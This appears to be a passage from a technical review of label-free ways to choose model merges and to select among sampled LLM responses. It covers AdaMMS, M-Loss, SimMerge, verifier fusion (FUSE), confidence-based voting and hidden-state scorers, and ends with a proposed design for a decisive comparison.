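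Accuracy can also be level where it is low. Suppose that the merges at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 answer "yes" to nearly every one of 100 yes-or-no questions and get half of them right. Only two responses change from one merge to the next, so the merge at 0.2 has a score of 4. The merges at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 get 80% right, but eight responses change at each step, so the merge at 0.5 has a score of 16. AdaMMS would choose the merge at 0.2, which is no better than guessing.

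Du and colleagues report no such failure, but nothing in the rule prevents it. They do exclude coefficients of 0.7 and above, because merges in that range often stop producing sensible language. Without that limit, a broken model that gave the same output for every question could look perfectly stable.

This could matter for merges between Qwen3's Instruct and Thinking models, where Lan and colleagues found that accuracy rises slowly at first and then jumps. How likely AdaMMS is to stop before the jump probably depends on the task. In competition mathematics, a weak model's wrong answers tend to scatter over many values, so they would change often from one merge to the next, and the early merges would look unstable. On a multiple-choice test, two weak models can easily give the same wrong letter, so the early merges could look stable.

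### M-Loss: does the merge behave like an ensemble?

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and averages their outputs. It often does better than a merge, but it requires storing and running every model. M-Loss measures how closely averaging the models' weights reproduces the effect of averaging their outputs, and it needs only unlabelled inputs.

The comparison happens at the activation function, because that is where the two kinds of averaging part ways. Let $h_p$ be the values that enter the activation function φ in one layer of source model p, and let $\alpha_p$ be that model's share in the merge. The M-Loss of the layer is

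$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert\, \phi\Big(\sum_p \alpha_p h_p\Big) - \sum_p \alpha_p\,\phi(h_p) \Big\rVert_2$$

For a single neuron, the M-Loss is the absolute difference between the result of averaging the models' values before applying the activation function and the result of averaging them afterwards. For example, suppose two models have equal shares and use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the neuron receives 2 in one model and −1 in the other, averaging first gives 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the M-Loss is 0.5. If the two values were 2 and 1, both orders would give 1.5 and the M-Loss would be zero.

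Wang and colleagues use this to explain why models fine-tuned from the same base merge well. They assume that a neuron's input in the base model is spread evenly between −k and k, and that fine-tuning shifts it by a random amount with standard deviation σ, much smaller than k. Their estimate of the average M-Loss for ReLU is $\sigma^2/(\sqrt2\,\pi k)$. Integrating directly under the same assumptions gives $\sigma^2/(8k)$, a little over half as much, but the loss still falls to a quarter if fine-tuning moves the models half as far.

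A low M-Loss means that the merge behaves much like the ensemble in one layer, for the inputs tested. M-Loss doesn't measure how good the ensemble is, so two identical copies of a bad model have an M-Loss of zero.

A low M-Loss in every layer also does not guarantee that the merged model's final output matches the ensemble's. Consider two tiny networks that multiply their input by a weight, apply ReLU and multiply by a second weight. Both weights are 1 in the first network and 3 in the second. For an input of 1, the networks output 1 and 9, so the ensemble gives 5. The merged network has two weights of 2 and outputs 4, although its M-Loss is zero. M-Loss is defined using the values that each source model computes with its own earlier layers, but later layers in the merged model receive their input from earlier merged layers.

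Eliasof calls this the merged-prefix mismatch and proposes a label-free criterion for when it matters, which compares activations in the source models with those in their plain average. Values near 1 mean that correcting for the mismatch will improve little on RegMean, a method that fits each merged layer to reproduce the source models' outputs. The criterion can help someone decide whether a more elaborate merging method is worth the effort, but it predicts only the improvement over RegMean, not the accuracy of either merge.

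M-Loss alone can't be used to choose a coefficient. The loss is zero when one model's share is 1 and the other's is 0, because there is nothing to average, so minimising it would always lead back to an unmerged model. Wang and colleagues instead use it to adjust TIES, keeping more of the weight changes for neurons with a low M-Loss and fewer for neurons with a high one. They tested this on image classifiers, so it is unclear how it would work on language models that reason at length.

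### SimMerge: predicting the operator from past merges

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) fixes the mixing coefficient at 0.5 and chooses among linear interpolation, SLERP and TIES. When merging three or more models one after another, it also chooses the order, because the order can change the result.

Their method first measures how similar two models are. It compares the weights directly and runs both models on a small set of unlabelled prompts, or probes, to compare their activations, attention patterns and token probabilities. A small neural network then uses these measurements to predict the benchmark score each operator would achieve. The method picks the operator with the highest predicted score, so only that merge has to be made.

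The neural network needs labelled results to learn from. Bolton and colleagues merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models with each of the three operators and scored the 720 merged models on benchmarks with known answers. The benchmarks covered code, mathematics, multilingual questions and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved information. Linear interpolation was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. Because the network learns from these scores, SimMerge isn't label-free for these four tasks, but it saves the work of benchmarking each new pair.

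For the main test, Bolton and colleagues used 60 new pairs. Each consisted of an expert, fine-tuned for the target task, and an auxiliary model fine-tuned for something else. They report how much of the gap between the two the merge closes on the target task:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{merge} - \text{auxiliary}}{\text{expert} - \text{auxiliary}}$$

If the auxiliary scores 40, the expert 60 and the merge 53, the merge closes 65% of the gap. SimMerge also averaged 65% over the four tasks, compared with 41.8% for linear interpolation, the best single operator. SimMerge's results ranged from 34.8% in RAG to 94.3% in mathematics. Always using one operator was risky. For example, TIES closed 83.3% of the gap in mathematics but did worse than the auxiliary model on multilingual questions.

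For merges of three models, SimMerge's merge order closed 11 to 47 percentage points more of the gap than a random order with the same operators. The same predictor also worked without retraining on models with 111 billion parameters, where its three-way merges scored 7.8% below the expert on average, compared with 12.4% below for the best single operator.

The pairs in the main test were new, but the tasks were the same, and individual models could have appeared in training in other pairs. The 111-billion-parameter result is stronger evidence because those models were also new. For tasks that weren't in the training data, Bolton and colleagues propose a version that keeps learning. It tries an operator, scores the merge and uses the score to update its predictions, so it again requires labels.

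Gap closed also measures only how well a merge does on the target task. SimMerge's two-model merges scored 14.5% below the expert on that task on average, so the expert is the better choice for anyone who cares only about that task. The point of merging is to gain the other model's skills, and a merge could score well on this measure by losing most of them.

### Predicting which models will merge well

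Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, ask an earlier question, namely which two models to merge in the first place. They fine-tuned an image classifier for 20 different tasks, which gives 190 possible pairs. For each pair they computed 28 measures of similarity, based on weights, activations and gradients, and combined them into a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \sum_{k=1}^{28} w_k\, m_k(A,B)$$

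They chose the weights $w_k$ to make the score correlate as strongly as possible with how much accuracy the merged model retained. If a merge keeps 90% of one model's accuracy on its task and 80% of the other's, it retains 85% on average. Measuring retained accuracy requires labels, so the method needs past results, as SimMerge does.

Zhou and colleagues used a test that was stricter than SimMerge's in one respect, because they repeatedly set aside one task, fitted the weights on the 171 pairs that didn't involve it and predicted the results for the other 19. Averaged over five merge operators, the correlation was 0.54 for one version of the classifier and 0.65 for the other. Those correlations are high enough to help rule out hopeless pairs, but too low to identify the best pair reliably.

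The most informative measure was the distance between the two models' gradients, which show how each model's weights would have to change to reduce its error. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 and 0.13. Computing the gradient of a classifier's error normally requires the correct class, so these measures may need a few labels even for a new pair of models.

The best weights also depended on the operator. Similar weight changes in the two models mattered most for TIES and for task arithmetic, which adds both models' changes to the base model. For plain averaging, similar gradients mattered far more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how well a model merges depends on its partner and the operator, not on the model alone.

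### Ranking finished checkpoints

Most of these methods can't do what NEX attempts, which is to rank about 20 finished merges of the same two models.

| Method | What it chooses | Labelled results it needs | Could it rank 20 merges of one pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMerging | Coefficients | None | Yes, by comparing entropy |
| AdaMMS | Coefficient | None | Yes, apart from the first and last |
| M-Loss | How much of each weight change to keep | None | No, because unmerged models score best |
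| CrossMean criterion | Whether to correct the operator | None | No, because all 20 get the same value |
| SimMerge | Operator and merge order | Scores of 720 merges | No, because it covers only one coefficient |
| Mergeability predictor | Which models to merge | Accuracy of merges from 190 pairs | No, because all 20 get the same score |

The CrossMean criterion and the mergeability predictor depend only on the two original models, so neither can be used to choose between mixtures of those models. AdaMMS is therefore the most interesting alternative to NEX. Comparing the two would take almost no extra work. NEX already requires every checkpoint to answer the same 100 problems, so one could count how many final answers change between neighbouring checkpoints without generating more responses or accessing activations.

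### Choosing with labels: 22 merges of a German–English model

Developers who have labels usually compare merges on benchmarks. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, did this for Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion parameters. They made 22 merges by averaging checkpoints saved late in training, to try to smooth out random differences between them. Some merges weighted every checkpoint equally and others favoured the latest ones.

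The team compared the merges with the unmerged checkpoint that it had already selected. It used accuracy and bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The merge with the best average rank was an equal mixture of 13 checkpoints:

| Measure | Unmerged checkpoint | Best-ranked merge |
|---|---|---|
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% |
| German bits per byte | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
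| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% |
| English bits per byte | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |

The merge was slightly better in German and slightly worse in English on both measures. The average of the two accuracies is 78.81% for the merge and 78.75% for the unmerged checkpoint, so using only the average would have favoured the merge and hidden the loss in English. Droste and colleagues kept the unmerged checkpoint. The differences are small, and some may be noise, but with separate scores the team could see that the merge would trade some performance in English for a gain in German.

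A label-free score can hide the same kind of trade-off because it also reduces each checkpoint to one number. Computing it separately on German and English prompts would help only if the score tracked accuracy equally well in both languages, and checking that requires labels.

Scores on labelled benchmarks can also be unreliable, because the training data may contain benchmark questions. After releasing the first version of their report, Droste and colleagues learned that their training data contained paraphrased questions from GPQA. The model's accuracy on the Diamond subset had risen from 32.3% to 43.4% late in training, but so gradually that it looked like ordinary progress. They have since removed GPQA from their results.

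## Whether activations add information to the visible output

Someone who samples 64 responses to a question already knows how long each one is, how probable its tokens were and which final answers the others reached. An activation score is worth computing only if it improves on the choice a selector can make from this information. The results so far don't settle whether any score does. Neuron agreement roughly matched majority voting at best. The deep-thinking ratio slightly improved a vote but was not compared with a random filter. NEX had lower regret than length, but in a test with only four rankings.

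### What activations could add

Let T stand for whether a response is correct, O for the output information and R for the activations, or a score computed from them. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, define the added information as the difference between the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with O alone and with O and R together:

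$$\mathrm{Gain}(R\mid O) = \min_f \mathbb{E}\big[S(f(O),T)\big] - \min_f \mathbb{E}\big[S(f(O,R),T)\big]$$

S is a loss such as log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. With log loss, the gain is the conditional mutual information between T and R given O, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The gain is zero if R does not change the probability of a correct response once O is known.

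How much information activations add depends on what the visible output O includes. A transformer computes its activations from the text, so anyone with the weights can recover them, apart from rounding errors, by running the question and response through the model again. If O is the complete text, activations can't add any information. Nothing else could add information about whether the answer is correct either, because the question and the final answer together determine that. The practical dispute is about a much smaller O, made up of length, token probabilities and the other samples' answers.

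There is good reason to expect activations to add information to confidence scores. A confidence score keeps one number per token, while the last hidden state of Qwen3-4B alone has 2,560. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic mistake and then copies the result onto the next line. Because copying is easy, it can give each copied digit a probability close to 1, even if its hidden states still represent doubt about the calculation. The hidden states would then contain a useful signal that is missing from the token probabilities.

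Most of what a hidden state represents, such as the topic, wording and grammar of the sentence, has nothing to do with correctness. A signal that does relate to correctness may be hard to extract, and a fixed formula such as counting active neurons may miss it. Because a score is a function of the activations, it can't contain more information than they do. If a score provides information beyond the visible output, the activations must contain that information too, but they may still be useful even if the score adds nothing.

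A simple predictor can also make R appear informative when it adds nothing to O. Liang, Yue and colleagues give an example in which O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is O². The chance of a correct response is 50% when O is 0 and about 73% otherwise. The predictions of a logistic regression on O alone can only rise or fall steadily as O increases, so its best fit is to predict 65% every time. Adding R gives the regression the right probabilities and lowers its log loss by 0.026 nats, even though R can be calculated from O.

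Length could easily cause the same mistake. If medium-length responses are the most accurate, an activation score that reflects nothing but length and peaks at medium length will still improve a regression that includes length only as a linear term.

### A test in which the right answer is zero

Liang, Yue and colleagues measured how often such comparisons go wrong. They used image classifiers, not language models, and "routing" values instead of complete hidden states. Routing values describe how computation passes through a network, for example which block of neurons processes an input or how heavily a layer weights the results of earlier layers. They reduced these values to one entropy per layer.

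To create a case in which routing adds nothing, they kept the real outputs and routing values of six trained models but replaced the correctness labels:

1. They split each model's 10,000 test images into two halves.
2. On the first half, they fitted a logistic curve that predicts from the model's confidence whether its classification is correct. They then froze the curve.
3. On the second half, they discarded the real labels and drew new ones at random from the curve. If it gave an image an 80% chance of being correct, they labelled that image correct with a probability of 80%.

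The new labels depend only on confidence, so routing can't contain any further information about them. The researchers then trained two small neural networks, or probes, to predict the new labels. Both received the output information, along with either the routing values or a row of zeros. The researchers counted an improvement if the 95% intervals for both log loss and the Brier score favoured the probe with routing.

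The probe with routing appeared to improve in 308 of 600 tests when confidence was the only output information, and in 528 of 1,920 tests across four different sets of output information. A linear probe never appeared to improve.

The cause was the rule for stopping training. The probes came from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, whose early-stopping option keeps the version with the best accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability is above or below 50%. If 80% of labels are "correct", a probe that predicts 55% for every image is as accurate as one that predicts 80%, but its log loss is 0.64 instead of 0.50. The accuracy rule left the output-only probe badly undertrained, keeping the version from the 18th pass through the data on average, when selecting by log loss would have kept the 56th. The probe with routing was nearly finished, with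 averages of 37 passes under the accuracy rule and 42 under log loss.

The researchers confirmed this by training each probe once for 100 passes and applying both selection rules to the same run. Selecting by accuracy gave 50 false improvements in 120 tests, while selecting by log loss gave none. In a second implementation, accuracy gave 83 and log loss again gave none. When random noise replaced the routing values, accuracy gave 80 and log loss none, so the extra input didn't have to come from the network to produce false improvements. Using log loss throughout the main test removed all 528 false improvements.

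### The corrected test misses small signals

The comparison was still poor at detecting real information after the stopping rule was fixed. When Liang, Yue and colleagues added an artificial signal worth about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 attempts.

A signal of that size could still be useful for selection. If half of the responses to a question are correct and scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.556. Bulut's within-question probe has about the same AUROC, which is enough to raise accuracy from 50% to a little over 60% when choosing among 64 responses.

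A conditional permutation test did better, detecting the signal in 21 of the 40 attempts. It swaps routing values between images, favouring swaps that are plausible given the outputs, and retrains the probe. It does this 79 times and counts the real routing values as informative if at most one reassignment does as well as they do. The swaps roughly preserve the relation between routing and outputs, so the real values gain little advantage from merely reflecting the outputs. An ordinary shuffle destroys that relation, and comparisons with shuffled routing gave 308 false improvements in the 1,920 tests.

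With the real correctness labels, the evidence for extra information was limited. Liang, Yue and colleagues tested 176 combinations of 22 model groups, two kinds of probe and four sets of output information. The permutation test found repeated evidence in 12, all from five groups built on the same architecture, DeiT. Eight of the 12 remained when the researchers changed how they estimated which swaps were plausible. None of the 176 also met the extra requirement that routing reliably beat random noise of the same width. Failing that requirement doesn't rule out a small amount of information, but the findings are far weaker than the uncorrected gains suggest.

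### What carries over to label-free scores

The audit tested different networks on a different task, so it doesn't measure how much a language model's hidden states add to the visible output. NAD, DTR and NEX have no trained probe that could stop too early, so this fault can't have inflated their selection accuracy. If one of them picks correct responses more often than random choice would, the gain is real, apart from any part due to luck or tuning on labels.

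Testing whether the activation score adds information beyond length and confidence again requires labelled answers. The test compares two fitted predictors, one using length and confidence alone and the other also using the activation score. The simpler predictor must be as well trained as the other and must allow for nonlinear relations with length.

Shuffling NEX scores among the responses would make selection worse even if NEX only measured length, because the shuffled scores would no longer reflect length. A fairer shuffle would swap scores only between responses that answer the same question and have similar length and confidence.

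### How good output-based selectors have become

Activation scores often face weak competition, such as random choice or mean log-probability. The stronger output-based methods combine confidence with voting.

Self-certainty on its own isn't enough. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks and one on predicting the output of programs. It averaged 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for taking the first response with a readable answer and 56.2% for majority voting. The paper therefore proposes Borda voting, which ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r

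$$v(r) = (N-r+1)^p$$

votes for its answer. Suppose the two most confident of five responses answer 17 and the other three answer 12. An ordinary vote picks 12. With p = 1, the answer 17 gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes and 12 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so 17 wins. With p = 0.3 the votes are more equal, and 12 wins by 3.6 to 3.1.

The best setting averaged 56.5%, only 0.4 points more than majority voting, and it was chosen by comparing settings on the test results. Confidence therefore added little to the votes. Self-certainty is more useful for code, where voting isn't possible. The responses it selected there beat the model's default response, which is written by always taking the most probable token.

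In *Deep Think with Confidence* (DeepConf), Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make better use of the same probabilities. They argue that averaging confidence over the whole response can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down, so they calculate it over windows of 2,048 tokens and score each response by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. They then keep the top-scoring 10% or 90% of responses and hold a vote weighted by confidence.

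The table gives accuracy in percent with 512 responses per question, averaged over four mathematics competitions and, except for GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Single response | Majority vote | Vote weighted by average confidence | Last 2,048 tokens, keep 90% | Last 2,048 tokens, keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
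| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.6 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Weighting votes by average confidence barely changes accuracy. Keeping only the most confident 10% of responses helps DeepSeek-8B a lot, especially on HMMT 2025, where accuracy rises from 69.6% to 83.9%. For the other two models, it raises accuracy by about half a percentage point on average and sometimes lowers it. GPT-OSS-120B drops from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model's confidence in wrong answers.

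Every result is an average over 64 repetitions, each of which draws new responses to the same questions. Averaging removes most of the random variation from sampling responses, but none of the variation from which 30 problems a competition included. The headline result on AIME 2025, 99.9% against 97.0% for voting, is a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

DeepConf can also stop responses early. It generates 16 complete responses to set a threshold, then stops any later response whose confidence falls below it. The stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than voting with 512 responses. Part of this reduction comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, which ordinary voting could also use.

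### FUSE: combining verifiers without labels

A user can also have other models read the responses, either language models asked to check the work or reward models trained to grade it. These verifiers vary in quality, and without labels it is hard to know which to trust. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of agreement among the verifiers to estimate how reliable each one is.

Suppose each verifier marks a response as +1 (correct) or −1 (incorrect). Let $\pi_j$ be verifier j's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Let b be the share of correct responses minus the share of incorrect ones. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the covariance between two of them is

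$$\Sigma_{jk} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_j-1)(2\pi_k-1)$$

Good verifiers agree with each other more because their verdicts more often match the same correct labels. For example, suppose three verifiers have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and half of the responses are correct, so b is 0. The values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The covariances alone give $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24} = 0.8$ for the first verifier, which corresponds to its accuracy of 0.9. This assumes that most verifiers are better than chance, since otherwise the signs could be reversed. When b isn't known, it can be calculated from covariances among three verifiers at a time.

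Real verifiers often make the same mistakes. That raises their covariance and makes them look more accurate than they are. FUSE tries to reduce the problem in three steps:

1. It turns each verifier's raw score into a yes or no with a threshold. If the verifiers in each group of three were independent, dividing their joint covariance by the covariance of two of them would give $-2b(2\pi_l-1)$, where l is the third verifier. The ratio would be the same for every choice of the other two. FUSE looks for the thresholds at which these ratios vary least.
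2. It estimates how often each verifier is right on correct and on incorrect responses. For every group of three, it uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a response is correct, then averages over all the groups.
3. It treats the averages as provisional labels and fits a logistic regression on the raw scores to match them. The response with the highest prediction wins.

Uneven ratios prove that the verifiers aren't independent, but verifiers with even ratios may still be tracking something other than correctness. If every verifier mainly rewarded polished writing, FUSE could accurately estimate how well each one detects polish.

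Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on 100 responses per question from two Llama models, with up to 33 verifiers. Three competing methods received labels for 5% of the questions, or 2,500 labelled responses on the 500-question MATH500 benchmark. The averages below cover GPQA, its Diamond subset, MATH500 and two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Labels used | Llama 70B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
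|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 63.1 | 43.4 |
| Majority vote | None | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Highest average verifier score | None | 77.9 | 60.1 |
| FUSE | None | 81.9 | 64.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 5% of questions | 79.4 | 59.9 |
| Logistic regression | 5% of questions | 82.7 | 60.8 |
| WEAVER | 5% of questions | 81.8 | 64.3 |

FUSE beats voting by 12 to 14 points, but simply averaging the verifiers' scores achieves most of that gain. The remaining 4 points come from estimating which verifiers to trust. The paper claims 27 wins in 40 comparisons with supervised methods, but its main results contain only 30 comparisons with the three methods that use 5% of the labels. FUSE wins 19 of these, ties one and loses ten, which is still impressive for a method that uses no labels.

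The advantage shrinks on harder questions. On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, FUSE scored 54.3% with responses from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 52.1% for random choice and 51.4% for averaging the verifiers' scores. On 123 olympiad problems, FUSE and plain averaging both scored 63.8%, and voting scored 57.7%.

These results show that the text of a response can support much better selection than voting does. But the verifiers also add knowledge that the original model may lack, and running up to 33 of them on 100 responses takes a lot of compute. An activation score that takes almost no compute could be worthwhile even if it did much worse than FUSE. It could also be added to FUSE as another verifier, since FUSE accepts any numerical score. If adding it improved selection, it would be providing information that the other verifiers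 did not.

### What supervision buys

Two recent methods use labelled responses to train a scorer that reads hidden states. Both beat majority voting, while the label-free activation scores rarely beat it by much.

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a response into steps at blank lines and takes Qwen3-8B's last hidden state at the end of each step. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters scores the steps, and the method picks the response with the highest average score. The researchers trained the scorer on about 133,000 responses, half of them correct, to mathematics problems with known answers. They gave every step the same label as its response. Because a wrong response can contain many good steps, they also let the scorer assign doubtful steps to a neutral class.

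TrajSelector selected a correct answer for 137 of 260 competition problems, choosing from 32 responses to each. Majority voting selected 124 correct answers and random choice 104, while a perfect selector would have selected 168. TrajSelector therefore closed 52% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and majority voting closed 31%.

The limit of 10,000 tokens per response complicates the comparison. On AIME 2025, random choice solved only 40% of the problems (12 of 30), while Fu and colleagues report 68% for single responses from the same model. The limit probably cut off many responses before they reached an answer. A scorer can therefore do much better than random choice just by recognising unfinished reasoning, and so could a rule that picks the shortest response. Yu and colleagues compare their method with voting and several reward models, but not with selecting responses by length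 or confidence.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, come closer to the comparison we need. Their method, STEP, uses a much simpler scorer, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. They trained a separate scorer for each model on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect responses to problems from the HMMT competitions of 2012 to 2023. While the model is writing 64 responses, STEP drops the one with the lowest average score whenever the graphics card runs out of memory. It then takes a weighted vote among the remaining responses.

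The researchers also tested the scorer without dropping any responses, so that every method was applied to the same set. The third method in the table weights votes by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which takes the text as input.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote (%) | Weighted by hidden-state scorer (%) | Weighted by reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
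| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 68.1 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.1 | 68.5 | 66.4 |

The scorer gained 3.3 points over voting on average, with the largest gains on the competition it was trained for. The full method, including dropped responses, also beat voting on a test of whether two programs do the same thing, by 1.7 to 3.6 points with three models, so the scorer had learned more than how to recognise good mathematics. People without labels for their own task can use a scorer trained on old competition problems, so a label-free activation score should be compared with it too.

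The full method was more accurate than DeepConf in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. In a separate test, Liang, Huang and colleagues paired correct and incorrect responses to the same question and found that the scorer ranked more pairs correctly than average token confidence did. Response length might explain that result, although question difficulty can't. In the example they plot, incorrect responses average 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. The researchers also scored the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each response's steps, but this doesn't control for length, because the same percentage of a longer response covers more text. If step scores tend to fall as a response goes on, longer responses will get lower averages even if the hidden states contain no further information.

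These experiments make it likely that hidden states contain useful information beyond the vote and average confidence. They don't show how much of that information would remain after accounting for length and DeepConf's local confidence, because nobody trained a scorer on those features with the same labels.

### A comparison that would settle it

A decisive test would calculate every score on the same responses. Researchers could sample 64 responses per question from at least two models and record each response's length, average confidence, lowest confidence in any window, confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, and the share of the other responses with the same answer. They would also score each response with NAD, DTR, NEX and a trained hidden-state scorer. They should fix all label-free settings in advance.

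The simplest analysis would pair correct and incorrect responses to the same question whose lengths differ by less than 5%. For each activation score, the researchers would calculate how often the correct response ranks higher, averaged over questions. A result near 50% would mean that the score's apparent accuracy came from length or difficulty. The researchers could then also match the pairs on confidence and vote share, but this would leave fewer pairs.

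A fitted model would make use of all the pairs. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the features of two responses and exactly one is correct, the model predicts

$$P(i \text{ is the correct one}) = \sigma\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subtraction cancels anything the two responses share, including the difficulty of the question. The researchers would fit f once with the output features and once with an activation score added, allowing f to be nonlinear both times and choosing both models by log loss. The test questions must not appear in training, even with different responses. The main result would be how many more questions the second model gets right than the first when each is used to pick one response out of 64.

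Before using the real labels, the researchers should check the whole procedure, as Liang, Yue and colleagues did. They could use only the output-based model to redraw which responses count as correct, keeping the number of correct responses to each question the same. The activation scores should then appear to help in no more than about 5% of redraws. Adding an artificial signal of 0.005 nats would show whether the test can detect an effect large enough to matter.

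The margin of error has to be calculated by resampling whole questions, because 64 responses to one question aren't 64 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose one selector is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions. With 30 questions, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Detecting a true gain of 3 points with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take almost 900 questions. The four 2025-style competition sets that most of these papers rely on have about 120 questions in total.

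At least half of the questions should be programming tasks. Voting isn't available for these tasks, so an activation score would only have to add information beyond length and confidence. This is also where the score would be most useful in practice.
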